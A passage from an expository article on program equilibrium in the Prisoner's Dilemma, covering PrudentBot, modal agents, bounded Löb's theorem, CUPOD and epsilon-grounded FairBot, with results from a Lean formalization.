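PrudentBot scores one point more than FairBot against CooperateBot and the same against every other opponent in the table. CliqueBot is the only agent that outscores PrudentBot against any opponent, and it does so only against copies of itself. The totals assume one opponent of each kind, so they would differ in a population with many CliqueBots.

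Two PrudentBots form a program equilibrium for the same reason as two FairBots, and so do a FairBot and a PrudentBot.

In the table, CooperateBot earns 2 from FairBot, as much as a FairBot would, and 0 from PrudentBot. A player therefore has a reason to submit something more careful than CooperateBot if they expect to meet PrudentBots, but not if they expect to meet FairBots.

### Why PrudentBot consults a third program

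PrudentBot checks how its opponent would play against DefectBot, which looks a little arbitrary because DefectBot isn't in the game. A program that looked only at how the opponent treats it would be preferable, but Barasz and colleagues proved that this approach can't work for a large class of programs.

The class consists of modal agents, programs whose rule is a logical formula about the opponent. The formula may refer to whether the opponent cooperates with the program itself and whether it cooperates with each of a fixed list of simpler modal agents. It may combine these facts with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", but each must appear inside a box, which means "PA proves that". The program therefore responds only to what PA can prove about its opponent.

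A modal agent has rank 0 if it consults no other program, as is the case for CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot. An agent that consults only rank 0 agents has rank at most 1, and so on. Each agent may consult only agents of lower rank, which prevents a regress of two agents consulting each other. PrudentBot has rank 1 because it consults DefectBot. Its use of PA+1 also fits the definition, since "PA+1 proves X" means the same as "PA proves that if PA is consistent, then X".

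Modal agents respond only to behaviour. If PA proves that two opponents always act alike, a modal agent treats them alike, even if their code differs. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it defects against a copy of itself that differs only by an added comment.

By the theorem, if a modal agent X of rank 0 and FairBot cooperate with each other, then X also cooperates with CooperateBot.

1. X's rule has a single input, the opponent's action against X.
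2. CooperateBot cooperates with X, and PA proves that it does.
3. FairBot cooperates with X, so PA must contain a proof that X cooperates with FairBot.
4. PA can check that proof. So PA also proves that the proof exists, and hence that FairBot cooperates with X.
5. PA now proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X and that FairBot cooperates with X. Any two statements that PA proves are equivalent in PA, and a modal rule gives the same result for equivalent inputs.
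6. X cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot.

Once FairBot has decided to cooperate with X, X cannot distinguish it from a program that cooperates with everyone. The two differ only in how they treat other agents, and DefectBot is the simplest agent to test them against.

#### Giving up FairBot

The theorem doesn't rule out a rank 0 agent that exploits CooperateBot but fails to get FairBot's cooperation. One reader of the announcement by Barasz and colleagues proposed such a program. It defects if PA proves a contradiction. Otherwise, it cooperates if PA proves that both players will take the same action, and defects if PA doesn't. The program cooperates with a copy of itself and exploits CooperateBot, but it and FairBot defect against each other.

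Its author defended this result. If FairBot's proof system were inconsistent, FairBot would find a proof of anything and cooperate with everyone, so the right move against it would be to defect, as his program does. FairBot can't rule this case out, because PA can't prove its own consistency, so it never finds a proof that his program will cooperate. He blamed FairBot, which "unfairly punishes you for defecting against inconsistent FairBots". LaVictoire found the argument interesting but still thought that a good decision theory should reach mutual cooperation with FairBot. His intuition seems right for anyone who has to play, because both players get 1 when they could have had 2, whoever is to blame.

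#### Two proof systems and no third program

Another design, TemptedBot, looks only at its opponent's action against TemptedBot but searches for proofs in a weak system W and a strong system S.

```
TemptedBot(opponent):
    if W proves that
          opponent(TemptedBot) = Cooperate:
        return Defect
    else if S proves that
          opponent(TemptedBot) = Cooperate:
        return Cooperate
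    else:
        return Defect
```

TemptedBot relies on unconditional cooperation being easier to prove than conditional cooperation. It defects to get 3 points if even the weak system can prove that its opponent cooperates, and it cooperates if only the strong system, S, can prove this. It can't be exploited as long as S is sound.

If W is PA and S is PA+1, TemptedBot defects against CooperateBot at every level. Two TemptedBots both defect at level 0, where everything counts as provable, so each finds a "proof" in W that the other cooperates. From level 1 onwards W no longer proves this, and both cooperate. TemptedBot therefore exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with its copies without consulting any other agent. The theorem allows this because it concerns cooperation with FairBot, not with copies.

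Written this way, TemptedBot is a modal agent of rank 0, so the theorem applies to its match with FairBot, and the two defect. Giving FairBot a stronger sound proof system doesn't help. If FairBot found a proof that TemptedBot cooperates, PA could prove that this proof exists and therefore that FairBot cooperates. TemptedBot would find this conclusion in W and defect. FairBot's system would then have proved something false, which a sound system cannot do.

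The result changes if both searches use PA but W's search is limited to short proofs. CooperateBot's cooperation has a proof of a few lines, so TemptedBot still exploits it. There can be no short proof that FairBot cooperates, since TemptedBot would find it and defect, and FairBot would then have cooperated with a defector. PA can prove this by checking every short proof. After that, the match is the same as one between two FairBots, and both cooperate. The theorem doesn't rule out this version because the fifth step of its proof fails here. PA proves that CooperateBot and FairBot both cooperate, but TemptedBot treats a short proof differently from a long one, which no modal agent can do.

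The drawback is that opponents need more proof power. When a reader suggested a program that starts with a similar search for short proofs, LaVictoire replied that it can't cooperate with an opponent that looks only at proofs of about that length, because the opponent can't prove that this first search failed.

### The case for exploiting CooperateBot

So far the extra point from defecting against CooperateBot has counted only as a gain. Some readers prefer FairBot's behaviour, because it rewards a program that cooperates with everybody.

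The argument for defecting against CooperateBot is the dominance argument from the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. That argument fails in program games when the opponent's action can depend on the program it reads, but CooperateBot cooperates with every program. An agent that cooperates with it therefore gives up a point and gets nothing in return.

Barasz and colleagues suspect that people resist defecting against CooperateBot because they picture it as a trusting person, so they offer a deliberately silly example in which it is a cold virus. You have a common cold and must decide whether to go out or stay at home to avoid infecting your friends. The virus can stay mild, or it can mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak. Going out counts as your cooperation, and staying mild counts as the virus's. You do better by staying at home whatever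 the virus does, but a mild cold with an evening out is better for both of you than a dangerous illness at home. This makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the virus as CooperateBot. Nobody thinks you should go out and infect people in return for the virus staying mild.

LaVictoire makes the same point using rocks as an example. The world has no built-in division between agents and objects, and anything that doesn't predict your actions can count as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot in some suitably described game. A program that cooperates with every CooperateBot would be "making concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on them".

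Both arguments have acknowledged limits. If the virus could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly, negotiating with it might make sense, but then it would no longer be a CooperateBot. You may also care about something that can't respond to your choices. LaVictoire answers that the payoffs should then include that concern. If you would rather spare the other player than take the extra point, mutual cooperation is worth more to you than exploitation, and the game isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. This seems to resolve most of the moral discomfort, but it doesn't cover the case where a third party cares how you treat CooperateBot and you don't.

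### Opponents who judge you by how you treat CooperateBot

In the discussion of the announcement, a commenter invented two programs, BabyBear, which can behave in any way, and MamaBear, which cooperates with you if and only if you cooperate with BabyBear. If BabyBear is a CooperateBot, exploiting it earns you an extra point now but loses you MamaBear's cooperation later. The commenter concluded that you have to estimate how many MamaBears there are for each BabyBear.

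Nate Soares discusses a similar case in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. The essay is about logical decision theory, a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if it set the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Soares argues that such agents cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want, and that they defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. He is responding to the assumption people sometimes make that these agents are nice to each other by nature.

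He adds an exception. Suppose that 10% of the opponents you might face are cooperate-rocks. The other 90% cooperate only with players who cooperate with them and would also cooperate with a cooperate-rock. With the payoffs used here, the two policies compare as follows:

| Your policy | Against a rock (10%) | Against a conditional opponent (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spare the rock** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
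| **Exploit the rock** | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |

Suppose some opponents cooperate with you only if you cooperate with CooperateBot. If you defect against CooperateBot, these opponents defect against you, and your best reply is to defect too, which earns each of you 1 point. If CooperateBots make up a share r of the population and the rest are these conditional opponents, defecting against CooperateBots earns 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r points on average, while cooperating with them earns 2. The two policies break even at r = ½, so cooperating is better when CooperateBots are less than half the population, and defecting is better when they are more than half.

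If you are otherwise the kind of program that FairBots and PrudentBots cooperate with, they give you 2 points whether or not you exploit CooperateBots, so their presence doesn't affect the choice. You gain one point for each CooperateBot you exploit and lose one for each opponent who objects, so you should cooperate with CooperateBots only if the objectors outnumber them.

The case for exploiting CooperateBot still holds in a single isolated game. Soares distinguishes between playing a cooperate-rock when that game is all that exists and playing the same game in a world where you might have met a different opponent. PrudentBot's rule is right for the isolated game, and for any population in which few opponents penalize it for exploiting CooperateBot.

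Soares thinks such objectors are unlikely. He argues that cooperating with a cooperate-rock is "not particularly virtuous", and that a player who doesn't want to be exploited should stop being a cooperate-rock instead of hoping that others will punish the exploiters. The payoffs support him. An objector gets 1 against PrudentBot, where FairBot would get 2. Against players who spare the rocks, it gets 2, the same as FairBot. So objecting loses points and never gains any, unless the objector cares about the rock, as MamaBear presumably does about BabyBear.

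Another commenter showed how the problem can arise even if nobody cares about CooperateBot. He described a series of programs that starts with CooperateBot at level 0. Each program above level 0 simulates what its opponent does against the program one level down, then copies that action. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot then defects against level 1, so level 2 defects against PrudentBot too, and the same happens at every higher level.

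Suppose PrudentBot meets each program from level 0 to level 10 once. It scores 3 against CooperateBot and 1 against each of the other ten, for a total of 13. A program that cooperated with all eleven would score 2 against each, for a total of 22. LaVictoire accepted the example but said he would go on defecting unless he expected the higher levels to be more common than CooperateBots, which he thought of as occurring naturally. As with the objectors, the choice depends on how common each kind of program is, which logic alone can't settle.

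### No program is best against every opponent

An opponent can reward or punish a program for any feature of its code. For any program X, somebody can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. X gets at most 1 from this opponent, while other programs can get 3. So no program earns the highest possible payoff against every opponent.

This opponent checks the text of the program it meets. Modal agents can't do this, but the same problem arises among them in other forms, so PrudentBot still isn't clearly the best modal agent.

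TrollBot is a modal agent that cooperates with a program if and only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore rewards cooperating with DefectBot, which a sensible player avoids. CooperateBot earns 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot earn 1 because they defect against DefectBot. More generally, Barasz and colleagues show that whenever two modal agents differ in their play against some modal opponent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. So no modal agent does at least as well as all the rest against every modal opponent.

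A reader of the announcement added UnfairBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects against it. No modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate. FairBot needs a proof that the agent cooperates with it and UnfairBot needs a proof that the agent defects against it, so the agent would have to cooperate with FairBot and defect against UnfairBot at every level, including level 0. But everything counts as provable at level 0, so a modal agent takes the same action against all opponents there. DefectBot earns 3 from UnfairBot and 1 from FairBot, while PrudentBot earns 1 from UnfairBot and 2 from FairBot.

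JustBot causes a different difficulty, because it is exploitable but no modal agent can exploit it. JustBot cooperates with a program if and only if PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates on the same condition, so the two act alike against every opponent. The most you can get from FairBot is 2, because its move depends on how you treat it. JustBot's move also depends on how you treat FairBot, so you are free to defect against JustBot itself. A program that recognises FairBot's exact text, cooperates with it and defects against everything else earns 3 from JustBot. No modal agent can do this, because it has to treat FairBot and JustBot alike.

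A modal agent can also fail because it checks only finitely many proof systems, and a sufficiently slow opponent's cooperation may be provable only in stronger ones.

Barasz and colleagues still regarded PrudentBot as good enough against the opponents one might expect to meet. Some of these ignore predictions, as CooperateBot and DefectBot do, and others respond to them sensibly, as FairBot and PrudentBot do. Barasz and colleagues didn't expect TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally, but they had no formal definition of optimality that would justify leaving them out. One reader suggested scoring programs against an average environment in which shorter programs are more common. That wouldn't obviously exclude TrollBot, whose rule is as short as FairBot's and shorter than PrudentBot's.

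## What happens when proof search is finite

No computer can run FairBot or PrudentBot as defined so far, because both consult an oracle. A real program needs a proof budget k, the greatest length of proof that it can find. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call FairBot with such a budget DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```
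BoundedFairBot(k)(opponent):
    if there is a proof of at most k symbols that
       opponent(BoundedFairBot(k)) = Cooperate:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

The budget counts symbols rather than lines because a single line of a proof could be too long for any computer to store. The search now always ends, but it can take extremely long. In the code that Critch and colleagues give, it tries every text in alphabetical order, and an alphabet of 100 characters allows 10²⁰ texts of ten characters. A better order could make the search much faster. If the first text happened to be the right proof, two bounded FairBots would finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that the two can finish on an ordinary computer with the search methods of existing proof software, but they list this as one of their paper's ten open problems.

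A small budget can keep a program from reaching mutual cooperation, but it can't make bounded FairBot exploitable, because it still cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates. With k = 10, bounded FairBot can't prove that CooperateBot cooperates, since the proof needs more than ten symbols. It therefore defects and earns 3, one point more than FairBot with an oracle earns.

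### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

Two FairBots with an oracle cooperate by Löb's theorem, but the theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, and a program that searches proofs up to length k won't find a longer one. The programmer can't fix this just by measuring the proof and raising k, because k is part of the source code. Changing it gives a new program and a new statement to prove, and the proof of that statement might be longer than the new k.

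When proof length is limited, the number of symbols needed for each step in the theorem's proof also matters. One of those steps was repetition, the rule that if X is provable, then it is provable that X is provable. If X has a proof of n symbols, a second proof can verify that the first is valid, but the second may be longer than n symbols. Let E(n) be the number of symbols the second proof needs.

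In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two bounded FairBots would do against each other. All of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Later, after five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% of roughly 100 computer science students and faculty predicted that the proof search would run out of budget and fail.

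They were wrong, at least for large budgets. Critch's theorem, which appeared in a journal in 2019, applies to proof systems that meet three conditions:

- The system can represent every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does.
- It allows abbreviations inside proofs.

Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. Suppose the system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. Then there is a threshold such that the system proves p(k) for every k above it.

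For two bounded FairBots, let p(k) be the statement that they cooperate on a budget of k, and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, each program finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. The system can prove this implication from the source code. If E doesn't grow too fast, the theorem applies, and the two programs cooperate for every k above the threshold.

The proof keeps the self-referring part much shorter than k. Suppose, for illustration, that verifying a proof takes 100 times its length, and let H(k) be the statement "if H(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, then the two FairBots cooperate."

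1. Suppose H(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols. The system can verify this in 100√k symbols.
2. Putting the proof of H(k) together with this verification gives a proof that the FairBots cooperate. Its length is about 101√k, plus a small multiple of log k.
3. For large k that is less than k, so the FairBots would find the proof and cooperate. This establishes H(k).
4. The argument so far covers all large k at once, so it is one proof with a fixed length N.
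5. Applying it to a particular k adds only a few multiples of log k. For large k, H(k) therefore does have a proof of at most √k symbols.
6. H(k) is true and so is its condition, so the FairBots cooperate.

With k = 10¹², √k is a million and the proof in the second step has about 100 million symbols, far below the budget. The fifth step also requires N to be less than about a million, but nobody has worked out N. The threshold exists, but Critch gives no figure for it. He estimates that E grows only in proportion to n in realistic proof software, in which case f need only grow faster than log k.

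Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replaced this estimate with a proof. They worked in one specific system, PA with two extra symbols for the two actions, and showed that E(n) is at most a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is enough for the theorem but of little use for estimating practical budgets. If we ignore all constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ is larger than k for every k from 3 to beyond 10³². The true threshold may be far lower, but their proof doesn't compute it.

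Critch proved that two programs cooperate even if their budgets differ, provided that both budgets are large enough and each program searches for longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. The extra length is needed because a proof about a program has to mention that program, including its budget. If the length needed to verify a proof is proportional to the proof's length, slightly more than 6ℓ² extra symbols are enough for an opponent whose code has ℓ symbols. The two programs can otherwise differ, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates.

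Bounded FairBot can cooperate without being certain that its opponent will. Critch and colleagues describe a version that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k and q of at least ½, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.95, both values are about 90%.

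### Proving that a search found nothing

Bounded Löb works because a successful search produces a proof that anyone can check, and E(n) limits the work needed to check it. When a search fails, there is no such proof to check, so to certify the failure the system has to prove that no text of up to k symbols proves the statement.

It can always do this by going through them all, but such a proof would be vastly longer than k. Is there always a shorter one that fits within k? Duclaux and colleagues show that there isn't, using a program that contradicts what it can prove about itself:

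```
AntiBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof of at most k symbols that
       AntiBot(AntiBot) = Defect:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

Suppose AntiBot finds a proof that it defects against a copy of itself. Then it cooperates, so the system has proved something false, which a sound system can't do. The search must therefore fail, and AntiBot defects. The statement "AntiBot defects against AntiBot" is true, yet it has no proof of at most k symbols. But anyone who could certify within k symbols that the search fails could read off from the code that AntiBot defects, and would have exactly the proof that doesn't exist. (The few symbols for reading the code don't matter here, since the argument counts the certificate as a proof of the resulting action.)

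This affects any program that needs to predict what its opponent does after an unsuccessful search. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of CupodTrollBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent's source code matches one particular program's, and otherwise cooperates. Bounded FairBot is a different program, so CupodTrollBot's search fails and it cooperates. To cooperate back, bounded FairBot has to prove within k symbols that a search with the same budget k fails. Nobody knows whether it can. If it can't, it defects against a cooperator and earns 3, only because it didn't find a proof of CupodTrollBot's cooperation within its limit.

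AntiBot shows only that some failed searches need too long a proof to certify. For CupodTrollBot and many other opponents, whether the failure can be certified depends on how briefly a system can prove that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. A sound system can prove this for any particular n, since it is a finite check, but Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some positive number ε. Whether about n symbols are enough is, as far as Duclaux and colleagues know, an open question. If bounded FairBot could certify CupodTrollBot's failed search within its length limit, the system would have a proof of about n symbols for n close to k.

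### PrudentBot on a budget

PrudentBot cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests, and this problem affects the DefectBot test. Bounded FairBot defects against DefectBot because it looks for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and finds none. To establish that bounded FairBot passes this test, PrudentBot must prove that the search fails.

Critch and colleagues listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues answered it by writing a program that runs both of PrudentBot's tests with the same budget k, and they worked out its play for large k. Here are its payoffs on each answer to the question about consistency proofs:

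| Bounded PrudentBot's opponent | If the certificate doesn't fit within k | If it fits |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 |
| **Bounded FairBot** | 1 | 2 |
| **Bounded PrudentBot** | 1 | 2 |

So the program exists, but it may not do what PrudentBot was designed to do. Under one answer, it exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with FairBot and its own copies, as before. Under the other, it still exploits CooperateBot but no longer cooperates with FairBot or its own copies, so a player who expects to meet copies of their own program would do better with bounded FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues report the outcomes without a certificate by default. They state that this is a convention and repeat their analysis with the other answer.

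This seems to contradict a claim that Barasz and colleagues made in 2014. They proved their theorems for programs with unlimited proof search, but wrote that "with the right parameters all of our theorems will hold" for bounded versions too. Their reason was that logicians already knew variants of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. They were right about FairBot. The claim also seems defensible for PrudentBot, because the bounded program in the table differs from theirs in an important way.

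The original PrudentBot runs its DefectBot test in PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent. The bounded program runs both tests in one system, so it is a bounded version of PABot, and two PABots defect against each other even with an oracle. Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget. That is true in their framework, where all programs share one system, but a programmer could still use PA+1 for the DefectBot test and keep the budget at k. The proof needed for that test is short in PA+1. PA refutes the statement that DefectBot cooperates, so if PA is consistent, it has no proof of any length for that statement. This argument covers every budget at once, so applying it to a particular k adds little more to the proof than the length of k written out. PA can verify that this short proof exists, which reduces the problem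 to the match between two bounded FairBots.

#### A larger budget for the DefectBot test

Suppose instead that both tests stay in the same system, but the DefectBot test gets a larger budget K. If K is large enough for a proof that checks every text of up to k symbols, PrudentBot can certify that bounded FairBot defects against DefectBot. Such a K has to grow roughly exponentially with k.

Passing the test isn't enough, though. Bounded FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that PrudentBot will, so it has to prove that PrudentBot's DefectBot test succeeds, and it has only k symbols to do it in. Repeating the exhaustive check would take far too many. Fortunately, it can argue by cases:

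- If FairBot's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails, then the exhaustive check is a certificate of that failure, and it fits within K.
- If the search succeeds, then the system has proved a statement that it also refutes. It is inconsistent and proves everything, including that FairBot defects against DefectBot, in only slightly more than k symbols.

PrudentBot finds the proof it needs in both cases, so FairBot's proof doesn't have to establish which case holds. The argument is short because it is the same for every k. With this argument, PrudentBot's rule reduces to its cooperation test, and bounded Löb gives mutual cooperation for large k. Two PrudentBots also cooperate with each other for large k, because each defects against DefectBot as soon as its cooperation test fails, and that test has the smaller budget.

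A larger budget therefore fixes PrudentBot, but the search takes an impractical amount of computation if the only available certificate is an exhaustive check of proofs up to length K. That certificate is exponentially long in K, and the number of texts to search is exponential in the certificate's length. Using a stronger proof system takes much less computation. Duclaux and colleagues did not check either repair, because they give both tests the same proof system and budget.

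### Cooperating unless there is proof of defection

Bounded FairBot defects by default. Critch and colleagues also studied its mirror image, CUPOD, which stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection":

```
CUPOD(k)(opponent):
    if there is a proof of at most k symbols that
       opponent(CUPOD(k)) = Defect:
        return Defect
    else:
        return Cooperate
```

CUPOD is ReverseBot with a limit, k, on the length of the proofs it searches. It never exploits anyone, because it defects only after proving that its opponent defects. But it can be exploited if k is too small. Against DefectBot with k = 10, it fails to find the proof, cooperates and gets 0. With k = 10⁹ (around 200,000 pages), it finds the proof, defects and gets 1.

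Like two ReverseBots, two CUPODs defect against each other when k is large. The proof uses the bounded version of Löb's theorem, as does the proof that two bounded FairBots cooperate. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to reveal their inner workings to each other should first consider changing from CUPOD-like policies to FairBot-like ones. CUPOD-like policies give others the benefit of the doubt, which works only while it is uncertain what the others will do.

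Critch and colleagues conjectured that when bounded FairBot plays CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, and their symmetry argument nearly proves it. Swapping Cooperate and Defect everywhere in the two programs turns FairBot into CUPOD and CUPOD into FairBot. The match is therefore the same, but with each action reversed, so FairBot must play the opposite of CUPOD. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot must be the one that defects.

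This argument has a gap, because exchanging Cooperate and Defect may change the lengths of proofs. A program might represent Cooperate by 0 and Defect by 1, and a proof about 0 may not have the same length as the corresponding proof about 1. One search could then succeed within k symbols while the corresponding search narrowly fails.

Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a system that treats the two actions alike. It has one symbol for Cooperate and one for Defect, and an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof, and because every symbol adds one to a proof's length, both proofs are equally long. A plain code number for FairBot would stay the same under the exchange when it should become the number for CUPOD, so the system instead builds each program's name from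 the two action symbols. With these names, the symmetry argument is valid at every budget.

| Row's program | against bounded FairBot | against CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded FairBot** | 2 | 3 |
| **CUPOD** | 0 | 1 |

The entries for a program playing its own copy assume a large k. FairBot scores two more points than CUPOD against either opponent, even though CUPOD, unlike FairBot, cooperates by default.

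Both searches fail in the mixed match. CUPOD cooperates and FairBot defects, but neither fact has a proof within k symbols. If there were such a proof of CUPOD's cooperation, FairBot would have found it and cooperated. Like the failures PrudentBot depends on, these two can't be certified on the same budget, but here that conclusion doesn't depend on an open question. The level method gives the same result for FairBot and ReverseBot with an oracle, where FairBot defects and ReverseBot cooperates from level 1 onwards.

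The proof covers only equal budgets because the exchange also swaps the two programs' budgets. It also requires a proof system that represents the two actions symmetrically. Without that symmetry, the result is still a conjecture, though it would be surprising if it depended on such a detail.

### What a computer has checked

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong by hand, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a small core program checks every step. The result has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Language models wrote most of it over about two months, following the team's definitions and design. Because Lean checks the proofs, a reader doesn't have to trust the models, only Lean itself, the logic library the proofs use, and ten definitions that fix what the theorems are about. Around 96,000 of the lines prove one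 fact, the limit on E(n) that bounded Löb needs.

The outcomes come from proofs checked in Lean, because the programs' searches are far too long to run. The main table covers twelve programs, which make 78 pairs, including each program paired with its own copy. Lean confirmed a definite outcome for 69 pairs. In the other nine, the outcome depends on whether a certificate fits the budget, and Lean confirmed only what happens in each case. All nine involve either bounded FairBot or a related program called CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. PrudentBot isn't among the twelve, so its undecided matches are in addition to these nine.

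Critch and colleagues described DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and mistakenly said that it cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID's designers wanted it to anticipate exploitation, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large k, it defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects also proves the statement it looks for, which makes it defect. By bounded Löb, such a proof exists.

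CIMCIC also looks for an "if … then" statement about its own cooperation, but it avoids this problem. A proof that CIMCIC defects would give it the statement it needs to cooperate. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so a sound system has no such proof. Two CIMCICs cooperate for large k, and so do CIMCIC and bounded FairBot.

DIMCID's behaviour settled another of the open problems from 2022, since bounded FairBot and DIMCID must both defect. The match between CUPOD and CIMCIC is only partly resolved. Critch and colleagues had already ruled out CUPOD defecting while CIMCIC cooperates, but the other three outcomes remain open, depending on which certificates fit. Critch and colleagues also asked for a general method for tracking how long every proof has to be, which would help with cases like this and might put numbers on the thresholds.

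### An opponent that is too slow

Some opponents remain out of reach even with an oracle. WaitFairBot takes advantage of the fact that a modal agent checks only finitely many proof systems. There is one version for each whole number n from 1 upwards, and PA+0 here means PA:

```
WaitFairBot(n)(opponent):
    if PA+(n-1) is consistent
       and PA+n proves that
          opponent(WaitFairBot(n)) = Cooperate:
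        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

If PA is sound, the consistency condition always holds, and WaitFairBot acts like a FairBot that uses PA+n. The condition affects only what other programs can prove. To prove that WaitFairBot cooperates, a program has to prove that PA+(n−1) is consistent, which PA+(n−1) itself can't do.

In the level method, WaitFairBot(n) defects at every level below n. From level n onwards it cooperates as long as its opponent has cooperated at every earlier level from n up. For n = 2 this gives:

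| Program | Opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WaitFairBot(2)** | WaitFairBot(2) | D | D | C | C |
| **WaitFairBot(2)** | FairBot | D | D | C | D |
| **FairBot** | WaitFairBot(2) | C | D | D | D |

Two copies of WaitFairBot(2) cooperate in the real play. Against FairBot, WaitFairBot(2) defects at level 0, so FairBot defects from level 1 onwards. FairBot is therefore already defecting by the level at which WaitFairBot(2) could first cooperate, and both get 1. CooperateBot cooperates at every level and gets 2 against WaitFairBot(2).

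A FairBot that searches in PA+2 would cooperate with WaitFairBot(2), but it fails in the same way against WaitFairBot(3). The same happens to any modal agent that defects against DefectBot. From some level onwards, such an agent always defects against DefectBot. If n is at least that level, the agent also defects against WaitFairBot(n) at level n, because WaitFairBot(n) acts exactly like DefectBot below level n. WaitFairBot(n) then defects at every later level, and the two never reach mutual cooperation. A longer search wouldn't help the agent, because it lacks an axiom.

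## Simulation in place of proof

A program that runs its opponent needs no axioms and no proof budget. SimBot, which copies whatever its opponent does against it, had only one defect: two SimBots run each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, removed it by letting the program sometimes cooperate without looking at its opponent at all:

```
EpsilonGroundedFairBot(opponent):
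    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    otherwise:
        return the result of running opponent
               on the source code of
               EpsilonGroundedFairBot
```

The programmer chooses ε (epsilon), a small probability such as 0.05. When two copies meet, Row's program cooperates at once with probability 0.05. Otherwise it runs Column's program, which either cooperates at once or runs Row's program again, and so on. Each call has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain has 1/ε = 20 calls on average. It goes past 100 calls about 0.6% of the time, and the probability that it never ends is zero.

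The last program in the chain returns Cooperate. Each earlier program copies the action of the program it called, so Row's program cooperates too. Column's program runs its own chain with the same result. Two copies therefore always cooperate, however small ε is.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The random exit corresponds to the first round, and each step back up the chain corresponds to a later one. The players play only once, since the "rounds" happen inside their programs' computations. The same method turns other repeated-game strategies into programs if they react only to the opponent's last move.

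The chain of simulations ends as long as one of the two programs has some chance of stopping at each step. In his 2022 note on compatibility, Oesterheld allows the other program to have ε = 0, which makes it a SimBot, and the pair still cooperates. SimBot never cooperates with DefectBot, so each player would prefer to submit SimBot and leave the random stopping to the other. If both submit SimBot, the chain never ends.

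### When cooperation is the best reply

Suppose Column submits epsilon-grounded FairBot, and Row submits a program that cooperates with it with probability p. Row's program gets the same input in Column's simulation as in the real game, so it cooperates with probability p in both. Column's program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p.

With the payoffs used here, a player gets 1 point for defecting and 2 points if the other player cooperates. Row's average payoff is therefore

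(1 − p) + 2(ε + (1 − ε)p) = 1 + 2ε + p(1 − 2ε)

If ε is below ½, Row's expected payoff rises with p, so Row does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. Always defecting earns 1 + 2ε, or 1.1 when ε is 0.05. At ε = ½ Row earns 2 whatever it does, and above ½ Row does better by defecting, because Column's program cooperates too often at random. The limit depends on the payoffs, and is ⅔ with Oesterheld's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

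The price of the random exit is that the program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε and then gets 0. A smaller ε lowers the price but makes the chain longer:

| ε | Average calls against a copy | Average payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

In episode 49 of his podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) objected to Oesterheld that this is wasteful. The proof that two FairBots cooperate has a fixed length, while these programs make more and more calls to each other as ε shrinks. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern. Every chain of calls between two such programs ends in Cooperate, so the compiler could return Cooperate without making any of them. But the compiler would have to analyse the opponent's code, and simulation is attractive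 mainly because it doesn't require this.

### What changes when FairBot simulates

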